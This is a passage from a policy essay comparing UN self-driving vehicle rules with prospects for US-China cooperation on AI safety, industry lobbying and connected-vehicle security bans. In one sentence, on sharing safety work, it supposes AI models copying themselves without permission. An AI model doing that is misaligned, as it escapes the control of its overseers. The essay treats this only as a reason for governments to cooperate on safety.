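A Hungarian approval could therefore be valid in France while the two countries belonged to opposing military alliances. Over the same decades, the United States and its allies used a committee called CoCom to keep advanced computers and machine tools out of the Soviet bloc. The two policies could coexist because headlamps had little military value. The Cold War is an encouraging precedent for vehicle rules but a doubtful one for frontier AI, because governments today treat frontier AI more like the computers CoCom restricted.

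### Russia after 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine put the forum under more direct strain. Euronews (2022), citing the Russian customs service, reported that in April 2022 the EU barred lorries registered in Russia and Belarus from carrying goods on its territory, except for cargoes such as food and medicine. Russia nevertheless remained a full member of WP.29.

Russia also kept leadership positions. In November 2023 its representative was still co-chair of the working group on periodic vehicle inspections, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *PTI informal group status report to WP.29* (2023). Two years later, according to ТК056, Russia led the task force on driver assistance. Russia, Ukraine and the United States all sent delegations to the commission's 2025 session (UNECE, 2025). In June 2026 Russia voted for the global text on driverless vehicles.

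Mutual recognition has held up less well. A type approval depends on factory checks that must continue for as long as production does. In November 2023 Russia complained that some parties to the 1958 Agreement were avoiding these inspections at Russian manufacturers without good reason, which could lead to the manufacturers losing their approvals. It also said that foreign authorities had ignored its requests to confirm that certain approvals were genuine. If no answer came within 30 days, Russia would treat the approval as never granted and keep the product off its market.

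This is Russia's account, and the only reply recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Regarding the creation of obstacles in the implementation of provisions* (2023) is a Dutch suggestion to use solutions from the Covid-19 pandemic. But the complaint shows how recognition can break down without anyone leaving the treaty, if an authority just stops visiting factories and answering letters. Russia said it would accept any approval in DETA, the shared database, without further confirmation, so a common record can replace some of the correspondence between officials who no longer deal with each other.

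By November 2025 the dispute involved specific vehicles. Russia had tested lorries approved in Spain and said they broke rules on noise and other matters. It said it would refuse Spanish approvals for the manufacturers concerned until Spain resolved the cases. Spain replied that it had checked the paperwork, audited the manufacturer's headquarters in October, and found no sufficient reason to withdraw the approvals. WP.29 thanked both countries and asked them to keep cooperating, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Non-compliance of commercial vehicles with UN Regulations* (2025).

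The treaty allows a country to exclude products that don't conform, so Russia may have had a legitimate case. But its position had changed somewhat. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Russia argued in 2017 that letting parties refuse certain emissions approvals ran counter to the 1958 Agreement. The forum has no inspectors of its own and cannot easily establish who is right about a lorry's noise. It can keep two hostile governments discussing test results, which has some value, but here the discussion did not restore the recognition that makes the treaty commercially valuable.

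### The American withdrawals of January 2026

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 31 UN bodies and 35 other organisations. The order, *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (White House, 2026), lists four of the UN's five regional commissions: those for Africa, for Latin America and the Caribbean, for Asia and the Pacific, and for Western Asia. It does not list the fifth, UNECE. IISD (2026), a Canadian research institute, takes this to mean that the United States remains a member.

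The memorandum gives no reason for the omission. UNECE also works on trade, energy, the environment and statistics, so its vehicle rules may have had nothing to do with the decision.

Less than two weeks later, GRVA met to approve the drafts on driverless vehicles, with the American delegation present. If the memorandum had listed UNECE, American officials would probably have had to stop attending, because the memorandum defines leaving a UN body as ceasing to participate in it or fund it, as far as the law permits. The review that produced the list was still under way in January. People outside the forum would make a decision like this, however good its working relations were, and their reasons might have nothing to do with vehicles.

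### What American and Chinese AI documents have in common

Functionalists would start cooperation on AI with a practical task that both governments already consider worth doing. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for one in 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, standards, draft laws and company papers. They left out international declarations because they wanted to see what each side tells its own public.

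The researchers read the documents in the original languages and marked 430 passages about particular risks or ways of governing AI. Two of them then rated the overlap between the countries' positions on each subject as strong, moderate or weak, and resolved any disagreements through discussion.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users, unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety, consulting outside groups |
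| Moderate | Fragile performance, bias, unexplained decisions, dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity | External audits, licensing, watermarks, model evaluations, adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, information disclosure, controls on inputs, liability, pilot schemes |

The overlap is strongest on uncontroversial subjects. It is moderate on dangerous capabilities, which matter most for catastrophic risk, because the two countries assess them differently. A leading Chinese research institute tested models for help with hazardous chemicals, but classed this as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. The test in President Biden's 2023 executive order was how much AI adds to what a person could already do with the internet. A model that repeats a textbook passage on a toxic chemical might fail the Chinese test and cause little concern under the American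 one.

The study probably overstates how much the governments agree today. The researchers collected their documents in April 2024 and relied heavily on Biden's order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. They also did not formally measure how consistently different people coded the passages. Still, the vehicle negotiators began with shared words like "reliability" too, and took years to turn them into requirements.

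### Which safety work rivals could share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, considered four dangers of rivals working together: the work could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets, or give a partner the chance to do damage. They used existing research and examples to judge how far each danger applied to four kinds of safety work.

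Two kinds of cooperation seemed the least risky. One is writing shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, because these mostly record what both sides already know. The other is research on how to verify claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. A partner might hide a flaw in a verification tool to cheat later, but the developers could reduce that risk by publishing the code and paying people to find flaws.

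Bucknall and colleagues were more cautious about shared infrastructure and evaluations, which test what a model can do. A shared computing cluster used for safety experiments could also be used to train a dangerous model. Tests of a model's ability to attack computer networks might require a country to describe weak points in its own networks.

To some extent, the experts already form the kind of community Haas describes. Bucknall and colleagues note that American and Chinese AI researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries. In 2017, China became the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, but most American safety research has no foreign co-author. Vehicle regulators also usually work for the authority that will apply the rule, whereas much of the expertise on frontier models is in companies that compete with each other.

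### The safety institutes and the International AI Safety Report

Governments have set up two international efforts that resemble parts of the vehicle forum. The first is a network of national AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that study and test advanced models. It began in November 2024 with nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Singapore, plus the EU. Its members ran a joint pilot test using British and Singaporean software. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

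China had not joined the network by then. It launched its own counterpart to the institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025. The network therefore does not have Chinese and American officials working on the same draft, as GRVA did, which is what made the vehicle rules notable.

The second is the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version appeared in May 2024, a full edition in January 2025 and another in February 2026. Thirty countries, including China and the United States, took part in the interim version, along with the EU and the UN. The United States reportedly declined to back the 2026 edition, while China remained involved.

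The report summarises research and does not recommend policies. In that respect it is like the guidelines that GRVA's groups wrote before they attempted binding rules, but no government has asked its authors to turn it into binding rules. It is also easier to include rivals in the report than in the network, because a panel can review published papers without giving anyone access to an unreleased model.

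### Whether safety work passes on capability

On an optimistic view, rivals can share a good deal of safety work without helping each other compete. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. The United States wanted Soviet weapons to have these locks because an accidental explosion could have started a war. It might similarly want Chinese developers to know how to stop a model from copying itself without permission.

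On a pessimistic view, safety and capability are much harder to separate in AI than in vehicles. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce the kind of answers people rate highly, makes models both better behaved and more useful. Even a test can help a rival, because evaluators trying to find out the most a model can do look for instructions that improve its performance. Developers later built one such instruction, "think step by step", into some of their products.

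Two governments might each test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. They could share the form on which a laboratory reports its result, and neither would learn anything dangerous. If they shared the questions, each would see which steps the other's experts consider difficult. If they also shared the instructions that got the best answers from the model, each might learn how to make its own models more capable.

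The optimists are mostly right about rules and reporting formats, which are what a forum like GRVA produces. A carmaker can explain what evidence its safety case contains without giving a competitor its driving software. The pessimists have the better argument about much of the research on AI models, especially research on weapons and cyberattacks.

WP.29 leaves out sensitive subjects such as espionage, and vehicle regulators can still write a useful rule about stopping for pedestrians. A technical forum on AI could do the same, but if it avoided weapons and cyberattacks, it would exclude some of the dangers that made an agreement between the United States and China seem necessary.

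## What carmakers and AI companies want from common rules

Vehicle regulators get much of their technical material from the companies they regulate. OICA, the international carmakers' association, submitted its first ideas on certifying automated vehicles in March 2018 (OICA, 2018), three months before WP.29 created GRVA. The method governments adopted eight years later looks much like OICA's proposal.

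A manufacturer that sells in China, Europe and the United States would like the same rule in all three. Industry pressure can therefore help rival governments agree, but it can also push them apart. The main American carmakers' association supported the UN text in February 2026, then asked Congress in September to ban Chinese cars permanently. AI developers have also asked for common rules, though mostly within the United States.

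### OICA's three pillars

Authorities have traditionally approved cars by testing a finished vehicle. A driverless car meets far more situations than anyone can stage, so OICA's *Proposal for the Future Certification of Automated/Autonomous Driving Systems* (2018) combined three methods, or "pillars": track tests, a drive on public roads, and an audit of the manufacturer.

Fontaine (2019), in *Harmonization*, a set of OICA slides for a conference in Tianjin, used pedestrians to explain how testing is divided among road drives, track tests and audited simulations. A pedestrian on a marked crossing is ordinary traffic, so examiners can see how the car responds during a road drive. A pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstacle is a rarer and more dangerous situation, so examiners stage it on a track. If a cyclist is also overtaking at that moment, the manufacturer simulates the scene and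 auditors check the work. The road drive is also meant to show that the manufacturer hasn't tuned the car to known test scenarios.

In early 2019, GRVA ran out of time to discuss an updated version of OICA's *Future Certification of Automated Driving Systems*. In March, OICA presented its ideas to WP.29 and stressed how much the industry needed governments to harmonise their requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Task Force on Automated Vehicle Testing (TFAV)*, an earlier UN task force already appeared to be using the three pillars as its starting point. By 2021, the UN method had grown to five pillars and a catalogue of traffic scenarios (GRVA, 2021).

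| Method | OICA's pillars, 2018–19 | Rules adopted in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Track tests | A pillar | Required |
| Driving on public roads | A pillar | Required |
| Audit of the manufacturer | A pillar | Required, along with a safety case |
| Simulation | Part of the audit | A separate kind of test, with rules on how credible the tools are |
| Monitoring after sale | Not among the pillars | Required, with reports to the authorities |

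The resemblance doesn't prove that governments copied the industry. GlobalAutoRegs' *Validation Methods for Automated Driving* (2019) lists papers from Japan and the EU's Joint Research Centre alongside the industry's at a meeting that July. A French paper published by the research institute IRT SystemX (2020) also called for public authorities to audit how companies design and validate their systems. Anyone who thinks about the problem for long will probably arrive at some mix of tests and audits. But OICA proposed its mix early, and the others had to respond to it.

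OICA also worked to make the method acceptable under both treaties. In February 2021, it and the suppliers' association CLEPA proposed certifying a company's management system for automated driving as one of two tools. According to GlobalAutoRegs, OICA's expert called the scheme suitable for both type approval and self-certification. Governments chose roughly this solution in 2026.

### How Chinese companies take part

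Chinese manufacturers have two routes into the talks, one of which is OICA. Fontaine described the Chinese carmakers' association, CAAM, as one of OICA's main contributors in 2019, and CAAM's head, Dong Yang, was due to become OICA's president at the end of that year.

The other route goes through the state. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology coordinates China's work at WP.29 through a national committee. CATARC, a state-owned vehicle research centre, provides the committee's secretariat and helps write China's national standards. Companies and institutes supply data and draft proposals, which the delegation presents as China's. The papers at the July 2019 meeting included a study of crash scenarios in China.

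American carmakers complain to their regulator in public letters, but Chinese companies mostly settle their differences with the ministry before a meeting, so outsiders can't easily tell which parts of a Chinese proposal the companies wanted.

### What companies told Washington in February 2026

NHTSA collected comments on the draft global text in docket NHTSA-2026-0034. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), whose members make most of the vehicles sold in the United States, supported a yes vote at WP.29. It wrote that rules that differ across states and countries raise costs and delay deployment, and that a good global text could open foreign markets to American technology.

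Most of the letter, however, consists of objections. The Alliance said the rule that a driving system "shall not cause" a collision was unachievable, because sensors can be blocked and a car needs distance to stop. It also argued that American standards should cover how a vehicle performs, not how a company develops it, whereas the draft even covered the qualifications of individual staff who work on simulations. And it feared that companies would have to report trivial incidents, because a crash could become reportable if somebody needed "medical attention", which might mean a bandage from a pharmacy.

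Consumer Reports (2026), a non-profit that tests products, wanted stronger checks and asked NHTSA to ensure that someone independent evaluates each safety case. Otherwise, the manufacturer alone would decide whether its car was safe enough. It also wanted companies to report how many miles their systems had driven. Crash counts are hard to interpret without mileage, since ten crashes in a million miles is a much worse record than ten in a hundred million.

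The Alliance and Consumer Reports both complained that nobody could measure a "competent and careful human driver", but for almost opposite reasons. A manufacturer that certifies its own car wants to know in advance that the car complies, while Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to be able to show when a car doesn't.

Other comments on the draft were more favourable. The Consumer Technology Association told NHTSA that it welcomed harmonisation but wanted reporting duties proportionate to risk. AAMVA (2026), which represents the state officials who license drivers and register vehicles, liked the draft's emphasis on performance.

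Waymo and Tesla testified to a Senate committee the same month. In *Written Testimony*, Peña (2026) asked Congress, on behalf of Waymo, to create a national database of crashes and miles driven and to make every manufacturer document a safety case. Waymo already has a safety case programme, which the German testing company TÜV SÜD has audited, so it could meet that requirement at little extra cost. In *Testimony of Lars Moravy*, Moravy (2026) asked, on behalf of Tesla, for clear national standards and the removal of outdated ones, but not for a mandatory safety case. Both companies warned that China would set the world's standards if the United States didn't.

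### Why a company would ask for regulation

Companies want to avoid the cost of making separate versions, and they also want to know the rules before they spend money. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) cites an International Energy Agency forecast of up to three million robotaxis by 2035. A company that wants to build 50,000 of them without steering wheels has to order factory equipment long before the first car is finished. If the law then requires a steering wheel, the company has wasted much of the money it spent on that equipment.

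Companies can get certainty from looser or stricter rules. Huang (2026), in *US eyes looser robotaxi rules as China sets national standard*, reported in July that American regulators might drop steering-wheel requirements for driverless vehicles while China was moving its mandatory standard towards approval. Suppliers thought these changes could bring robotaxis sooner. Sidley describes the SELF DRIVE Act, a US bill that would replace state-by-state rules with a clearer federal framework.

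Accidents give companies another reason to want common rules. In October 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had thrown her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits and said the company had withheld video of the incident. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Waymo has had problems too. It defended its safety record to the Senate after federal agencies began investigating a collision with a child near a school (Shepardson, 2026, *Waymo to defend self-driving safety record, warn on China*). In May it recalled 3,791 driving systems because the software might let a car drive into standing water, according to a letter from NHTSA (2026). It issued another recall in June over closed motorway construction zones.

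In a 2024 survey by Consumer Reports, 68% of American adults wanted stricter safety standards for automated vehicles than for ordinary ones, and only 3% wanted looser standards. With an outside check, a company doesn't have to ask those people to take its word that its cars are safe. The check also protects careful companies' reputations from damage by careless competitors. By July 2026 the Trump administration was working on requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road, in response to mishaps, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

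### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for instance to keep out new competitors. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). They say a critic has to show that a rule favours the industry over the public interest, and that the industry deliberately brought this about.

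A fair amount of evidence supports the charge against the vehicle rules. OICA proposed the outline of the method, and carmakers' associations helped run the secretariat of the group that drafted the text. OICA also has an expert group for each of WP.29's working parties, which few governments besides the largest could afford. The text sets almost no numerical limits, and the manufacturer writes the safety case that its approval depends on. Preparing a safety case is largely a fixed cost, so it burdens small newcomers most.

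Some evidence points the other way. The draft contained much that American carmakers disliked, including audits of internal processes and the ban on causing collisions, which still applies in principle. Manufacturers must also monitor their cars after sale, which OICA's original pillars didn't include. Consumer Reports, which has no interest in weak rules, thought it significant that the draft required both a safety management system and a safety case.

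It is less clear whether carmakers want the missing figures. Their absence spares a manufacturer from failing a fixed test, but the Alliance complained about it because American law requires objective standards. That complaint may not be entirely sincere. The Alliance also called it premature to write the human-driver benchmark into law while researchers are still working on it, and a company that insists on perfect measurements can postpone a rule for years.

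Carmakers clearly influenced the method, probably more than anyone else outside government. The claim that they captured the regulators is weaker, because nobody has identified a stricter text that governments would have adopted without the industry. That claim would become much stronger if authorities started accepting poorly supported safety cases from companies they know well.

### The campaign to ban Chinese cars

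On 3 September 2026 the Alliance asked congressional leaders to permanently ban Chinese connected vehicles and their hardware and software before the session ended in January. AsiaOne's *Automakers urge Congress to quickly pass law banning Chinese cars* (2026) lists General Motors, Ford, Toyota, Volkswagen and Hyundai among the group's members, so the campaign represented foreign as well as American carmakers.

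Tariffs and federal restrictions already kept Chinese brands out. A later administration could relax those restrictions, but an act of Congress would be harder to undo. John Bozzella, who leads the Alliance, argued that Chinese manufacturers sell subsidised cars and that the cars can send sensitive data to the Chinese Communist Party, according to Carscoops' *US Automakers Demanding A China Car Ban Include Two With Chinese Owners*.

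The Alliance repeated its request in November. Rivers (2026) reports in *U.S. Automakers Still Pushing For Complete Ban Of Chinese Cars* that Bozzella pointed to the EU, which had imported more than 1.1 million Chinese-built vehicles in eight months, more than in all of 2025. That figure shows how well Chinese cars compete, but not whether they spy on anyone. The security concern may still be genuine, but here it also benefits companies that would lose customers to cheaper cars.

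The Alliance's members don't all have the same interests. The Chinese company Geely owns Volvo, and Chinese investors own nearly a fifth of Mercedes-Benz, a larger share than one Senate proposal would allow. The Alliance therefore wants a ban that exempts its own members. Ford's chief executive doubts that any barrier will last, and told staff earlier in the year to expect Chinese cars in the United States within five to ten years.

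A company that earns most of its money in America has a commercial reason to support both the UN text and the ban. A common technical rule may help it sell abroad, and the ban protects its sales at home. In the same testimony, Waymo asked for a national safety standard and supported excluding Chinese driving software. An industry can therefore help rival governments agree on what makes a car safe while asking one of them to ban another's cars, even if they are safe.

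### What AI developers have asked for

In March 2025, OpenAI took a similar pair of positions in its advice to the White House on a national AI plan. It asked for relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures, in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. It also called the Chinese developer DeepSeek state-controlled and suggested that the United States and its closest partners ban Chinese models that create security risks.

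Anthropic asked for more regulation in the United States. In June 2025 its chief executive opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, and in July the company proposed requiring the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. In September it endorsed SB 53, California's frontier AI bill, though it said it would prefer a federal law. On China, it asked for tighter export controls on advanced chips.

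AI companies also split over the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, up from roughly $1.8 million and $0.7 million the year before. Meta reported about $26 million, across all subjects. These filings list the bills and topics a company discussed, but seldom what it asked for. Political donations are more revealing. Leading the Future, a campaign group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised about $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who want a single national framework with light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates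 who favour stronger safeguards.

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of seeking regulatory capture by spreading fear. Like Waymo, Anthropic had endorsed a law that required much of what it already did. But that law, SB 53, places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so it burdens established companies and largely spares start-ups. Stigler's theory would predict a law that burdens start-ups more than established companies.

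Chinese developers publish much less about the laws they want. In December 2024 seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, signed safety commitments through the AI Industry Alliance. The commitments include setting up safety teams and testing their models. A research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology organises the alliance, so Chinese AI companies speak through the same ministry as Chinese carmakers.

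Chinese and American companies have signed at least one common text. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the Chinese developer Zhipu joined OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others in promising to publish safety frameworks and to say which risks they would consider intolerable. The promises are voluntary, and each company sets its own limits.

### Four sets of rules and one compliance department

American developers often complain about a patchwork of state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours for reporting. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 adds yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Under the EU's code,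 the deadline for a first report ranges from 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

These differences are a nuisance, but a company can handle most of them with one process. It can write a single framework, report every incident by the shortest deadline, and use the Illinois auditor's findings everywhere. It doesn't have to train separate models for California and New York. State laws on narrower subjects, such as chatbots for children or software that screens job applicants, are more likely to require changes to the product itself.

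The states have also moved closer together without a federal law. New York's governor had the RAISE Act reworked to follow California's law, SB 53, more closely. In August 2025 OpenAI asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency, which would be close to mutual recognition. SB 53 allows the state to accept federal incident reporting in place of its own if the federal requirements are at least as strict.

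Some pressure towards one standard already connects American states with the EU, but it barely reaches China. No Chinese developer was among the code's signatories when the European Commission published the list in August 2025. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A common estimate of a model's training operations is six times its active parameters times the number of text fragments it trained on. For DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, that gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. Newer Chinese models may use more, but a developer with few American customers would still have little reason to follow Californian law.

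A federal law would do little to change this. Companies want one mainly to replace the state laws, and they could get that without an agreement with Beijing.

### Losing a sale and losing a lead

A robotaxi maker that fails to win approval in Germany loses sales there until it fixes the problem, but its competitors have to pass the same check to enter the market.

An AI developer can often release a model without anyone's approval, and its main worry is a competitor that moves faster. Suppose a developer expects its new model to stay ahead of everyone else's for six months. Spending three extra months on safety tests before release would halve that lead, unless every other developer had to do the same. If a rule requiring the tests binds only American developers, a Chinese competitor gains three months on all of them.

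AI companies have allowed for competition in their safety policies. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that such commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

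Robotaxi companies face some of the same pressure. Sidley notes that American transport officials have described their work on automated driving as "a race with China to out-innovate". But a robotaxi company can't sell in Germany if it skips its tests, and after a serious crash it may not be able to operate anywhere. An AI laboratory may gain time, and lose no customers, by skipping tests on a model it uses only for its own research.

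A developer that would prefer to go more slowly, but fears falling behind if it does so alone, also has good reason to ask for regulation that binds everyone. It would need to know that its competitors were obeying, though, and a company in San Francisco can't check what a laboratory in Hangzhou is training.

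## National security limits on the agreement

WP.29 can work without its members trusting each other's companies, because governments deal with distrust through separate laws on who may supply a car's software, where its data may go and who may own its manufacturer. On 25 June 2026, the day after the vote on driverless vehicles, the Swedish carmaker Polestar said the US government was forcing it to stop selling cars in the US from the 2027 model year. The government acted on national security grounds, not because of how the cars steer or brake. Mannes and Shepardson report in *US cranks up pressure on China EVs with Polestar ban* that the Chinese carmaker Geely owns most of Polestar, and that the ban also covers the model Volvo builds for Polestar in South Carolina.

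### What the American rule covers

The US Commerce Department adopted its connected vehicles rule in January 2025, under the Biden administration, and the Trump administration has kept it. The rule covers a car's automated driving system and its connectivity system, meaning the parts that communicate by radio above 450 megahertz, such as those for mobile data, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth.

The legal text of the American ban, *ICTS Supply Chain* (eCFR, 2025), defines an automated driving system much as the UN rules do. The department believes its definition covers only SAE Level 3 and above, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The ban and the UN rules therefore apply to the same kind of product.

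| Chinese or Russian technology | Connectivity system | Automated driving system |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Illegal from model year 2027 | Illegal from model year 2027 |
| Hardware | Illegal from model year 2030 | Not covered |

The ban starts on 1 January 2029 for hardware without a model year, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Finalizes Rule to Secure Connected Vehicle Supply Chains* (2025).

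The rule also applies to manufacturers under Chinese or Russian control. From model year 2027, they may not sell connected cars in the United States, even if they build the cars there and buy all the relevant parts elsewhere. They also may not offer commercial services with driverless cars, which the department expects to include robotaxis, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Final Rule to Address Connected Vehicle National Security Concerns*.

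The department first considered six systems, including battery management. It cut the list to two, partly because commenters asked for a narrower rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025). The final rule leaves out laser sensors, most open-source software and vehicles over 10,000 pounds, such as heavy lorries and buses. Employing Chinese engineers doesn't by itself bring a supplier under the ban.

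Carmakers may keep Chinese software that dates from before 17 March 2026, but only if no Chinese company maintains or alters it afterwards. If someone finds a security flaw in that code, the carmaker must repair it without help from the company that wrote it.

Enforcement resembles American self-certification. At least 60 days before the first sale of each model year, the manufacturer declares that its software has no Chinese or Russian origin, and it keeps the evidence in case the department asks for it. A company that can't make this declaration may apply for a specific authorization. According to DLA Piper's *Connected vehicles rule takes effect* (2026), the application must propose ways to reduce the risk, and the department aims to decide within 90 days.

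### The threat the department described

The department warned that China or Russia could use a car to collect sensitive data or take control of it remotely. A car's telematics unit, its main link to the outside, collects and transmits information such as location, speed and sometimes voices. A driving system has access to nearly every other part of the car. The department gave the example of a software update that opens a door while the car is moving.

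The department then argued that Chinese companies could not refuse to help their government. Chinese security laws allow the state to demand their cooperation and often forbid them to reveal that it did. Companies must also report software flaws to the authorities before fixing them, so state hackers can exploit the flaws first. The department cited Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that has broken into critical American infrastructure networks.

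One commenter called the threats hypothetical and said Chinese companies had good reason to avoid starting a conflict. The Bureau of Industry and Security conceded that many of the risks were "forward-looking" but said China might still decide the strategic benefit outweighed the harm.

Acting early makes sense if an attack would come only once, for instance at the start of a war. But the department's case depends on what a company could be forced to do in future, which no test of the car can determine. The UN cybersecurity rule can't determine it either, because the rule relies on the manufacturer's good faith.

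### A wider ban before Congress

In early December 2026, two Republicans and two Democrats from Michigan and Ohio announced a House-Senate agreement on the Connected Vehicle Security Act. The 2025 rule mainly targets technology that could spy on drivers or take control of their cars. From 1 January 2027, the latest House text would also ban any motor vehicle designed or made primarily in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, according to EconoTimes' *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle Security Bill With House Review Possible*. The House text's hardware list includes some of the battery electronics that the Commerce Department had dropped.

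The law would expire after 15 years unless the commerce secretary certified that national security still required it, and each extension could last five years. A company that broke the law would pay at least $1.5 million or five times the value of the transaction, whichever is more.

As of 5 December, neither chamber had passed the bill. The House may vote in the week of 7 December, under an expedited procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. The Senate and the president would then have to approve it. Stumpf notes in *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042* that President Trump has invited Chinese carmakers to build cars in the United States.

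The Senate's commerce committee unanimously approved its version of the bill in July, and Nissan and Stellantis welcomed the vote, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Moreno (2026). But Li (2026) reports in *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban* that the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, warned that the bill needed substantial changes before it could become law.

The sponsors have given both security and economic reasons from the start. The first finding in the U.S. Senate's *Connected Vehicle Security Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced in April, concerns jobs and industrial competitiveness. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026), one sponsor begins with American manufacturing before calling Chinese cars "rolling data collection devices".

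A manufacturer might answer a security objection by storing its data in America or letting someone else control its software, but it can't answer the economic objection, which gets stronger as its cars become better and cheaper. Chinese brands had 14.6% of the European market in September, according to Stumpf, and that worries the sponsors whether or not the cars are secure.

### China's rules for foreign cars

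China restricted foreign cars on security grounds several years earlier. In 2021 Chinese authorities barred Teslas from military sites and some government compounds because the cars have cameras. Since October of that year, carmakers have had to store "important data" in China and pass a government assessment before sending it abroad. Important data includes traffic around military sites, video that shows faces or number plates outside the car, and personal information on more than 100,000 people. A robotaxi fleet would record much of this in normal use.

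Maps are also sensitive. In August 2022 China's Ministry of Natural Resources ruled that collecting precise location and road data with a car's sensors counts as surveying, which Chinese law reserves for licensed companies. Foreign carmakers must therefore work with a licensed Chinese mapping firm.

The UN rules would require a foreign robotaxi company to have evidence about Chinese roads for its safety case, but these restrictions would prevent it from freely sending its recordings to engineers in California. It would have to analyse them in China, probably with a local partner.

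Still, a foreign company can stay in the Chinese market by meeting China's conditions. Tesla set up a data centre in Shanghai in 2021, and in 2024 the Chinese carmakers' association listed its Shanghai-built models among those that met the data rules. Polestar had no comparable way to stay in the United States after the Commerce Department refused its application.

China is also about to require more connectivity. Kong (2026), in *China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten ban*, reports that newly approved models with driver assistance must support continuous safety monitoring, data recording and remote management from January 2027. Chinese regulators regard the connection as safety equipment, but American officials see a similar connection under Chinese control as a way to spy on drivers or stop their cars. Both have a point, because a connection used to send data about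 a faulty brake can also be used to send data about where the car has been. A manufacturer that sells in both countries may need a separate connectivity system for each, which would cancel part of the savings that common rules were meant to bring.

### Europe's argument over BYD

Chinese carmakers sell far more cars in Europe than in America. On 4 November 2026, fourteen members of the European Parliament asked the European Commission to have the EU's cybersecurity agency assess BYD, China's best-known electric carmaker. They also asked whether the Commission would consider excluding BYD from public contracts, according to Gasgoo's *European Parliament Members Call for Assessment of BYD Vehicle Security Risks* (2026).

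BYD replied that nobody in China can remotely access data from its European cars. It also has a factory in Hungary, so a broad ban would eliminate some European jobs.

The Oslo transport company Ruter investigated a similar concern about buses in 2025. It took a Chinese Yutong bus and a Dutch bus underground, away from outside signals, and examined which systems the manufacturers could access remotely. Yutong had access to the battery and power controls for updates and diagnostics, so in theory it could have stopped the bus. The Dutch bus couldn't receive software updates over the air. Ruter did not report that Yutong had ever misused its access.

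The test showed that the access existed, but Tesla, Volkswagen and any other manufacturer that updates its vehicles remotely have similar access. Whether it is a concern depends on the manufacturer and which government can give it orders. In January 2026 the Commission proposed a law that would let it restrict "high-risk" technology suppliers in several sectors, including connected vehicles. That would bring the EU closer to the American approach, although governments can also take a narrower step and keep certain cars away from military bases.

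### One robotaxi in three countries

Suppose that, once UN Regulation No. 185 is in force, a Chinese company obtains German approval for its robotaxi under it. Japan would have to accept the approval if it applies the Regulation, but the United States would bar the same vehicle, however good its safety case.

Even if the company bought American software and built the car in Ohio, its Chinese ownership would still rule it out. It could then apply for a specific authorization. Volvo Cars, which also belongs to the Geely group, says it received one in May 2026 after talks with American officials that covered its governance. Polestar did not receive one, although Volvo builds some of Polestar's cars. A strong safety record would not have decided either case.

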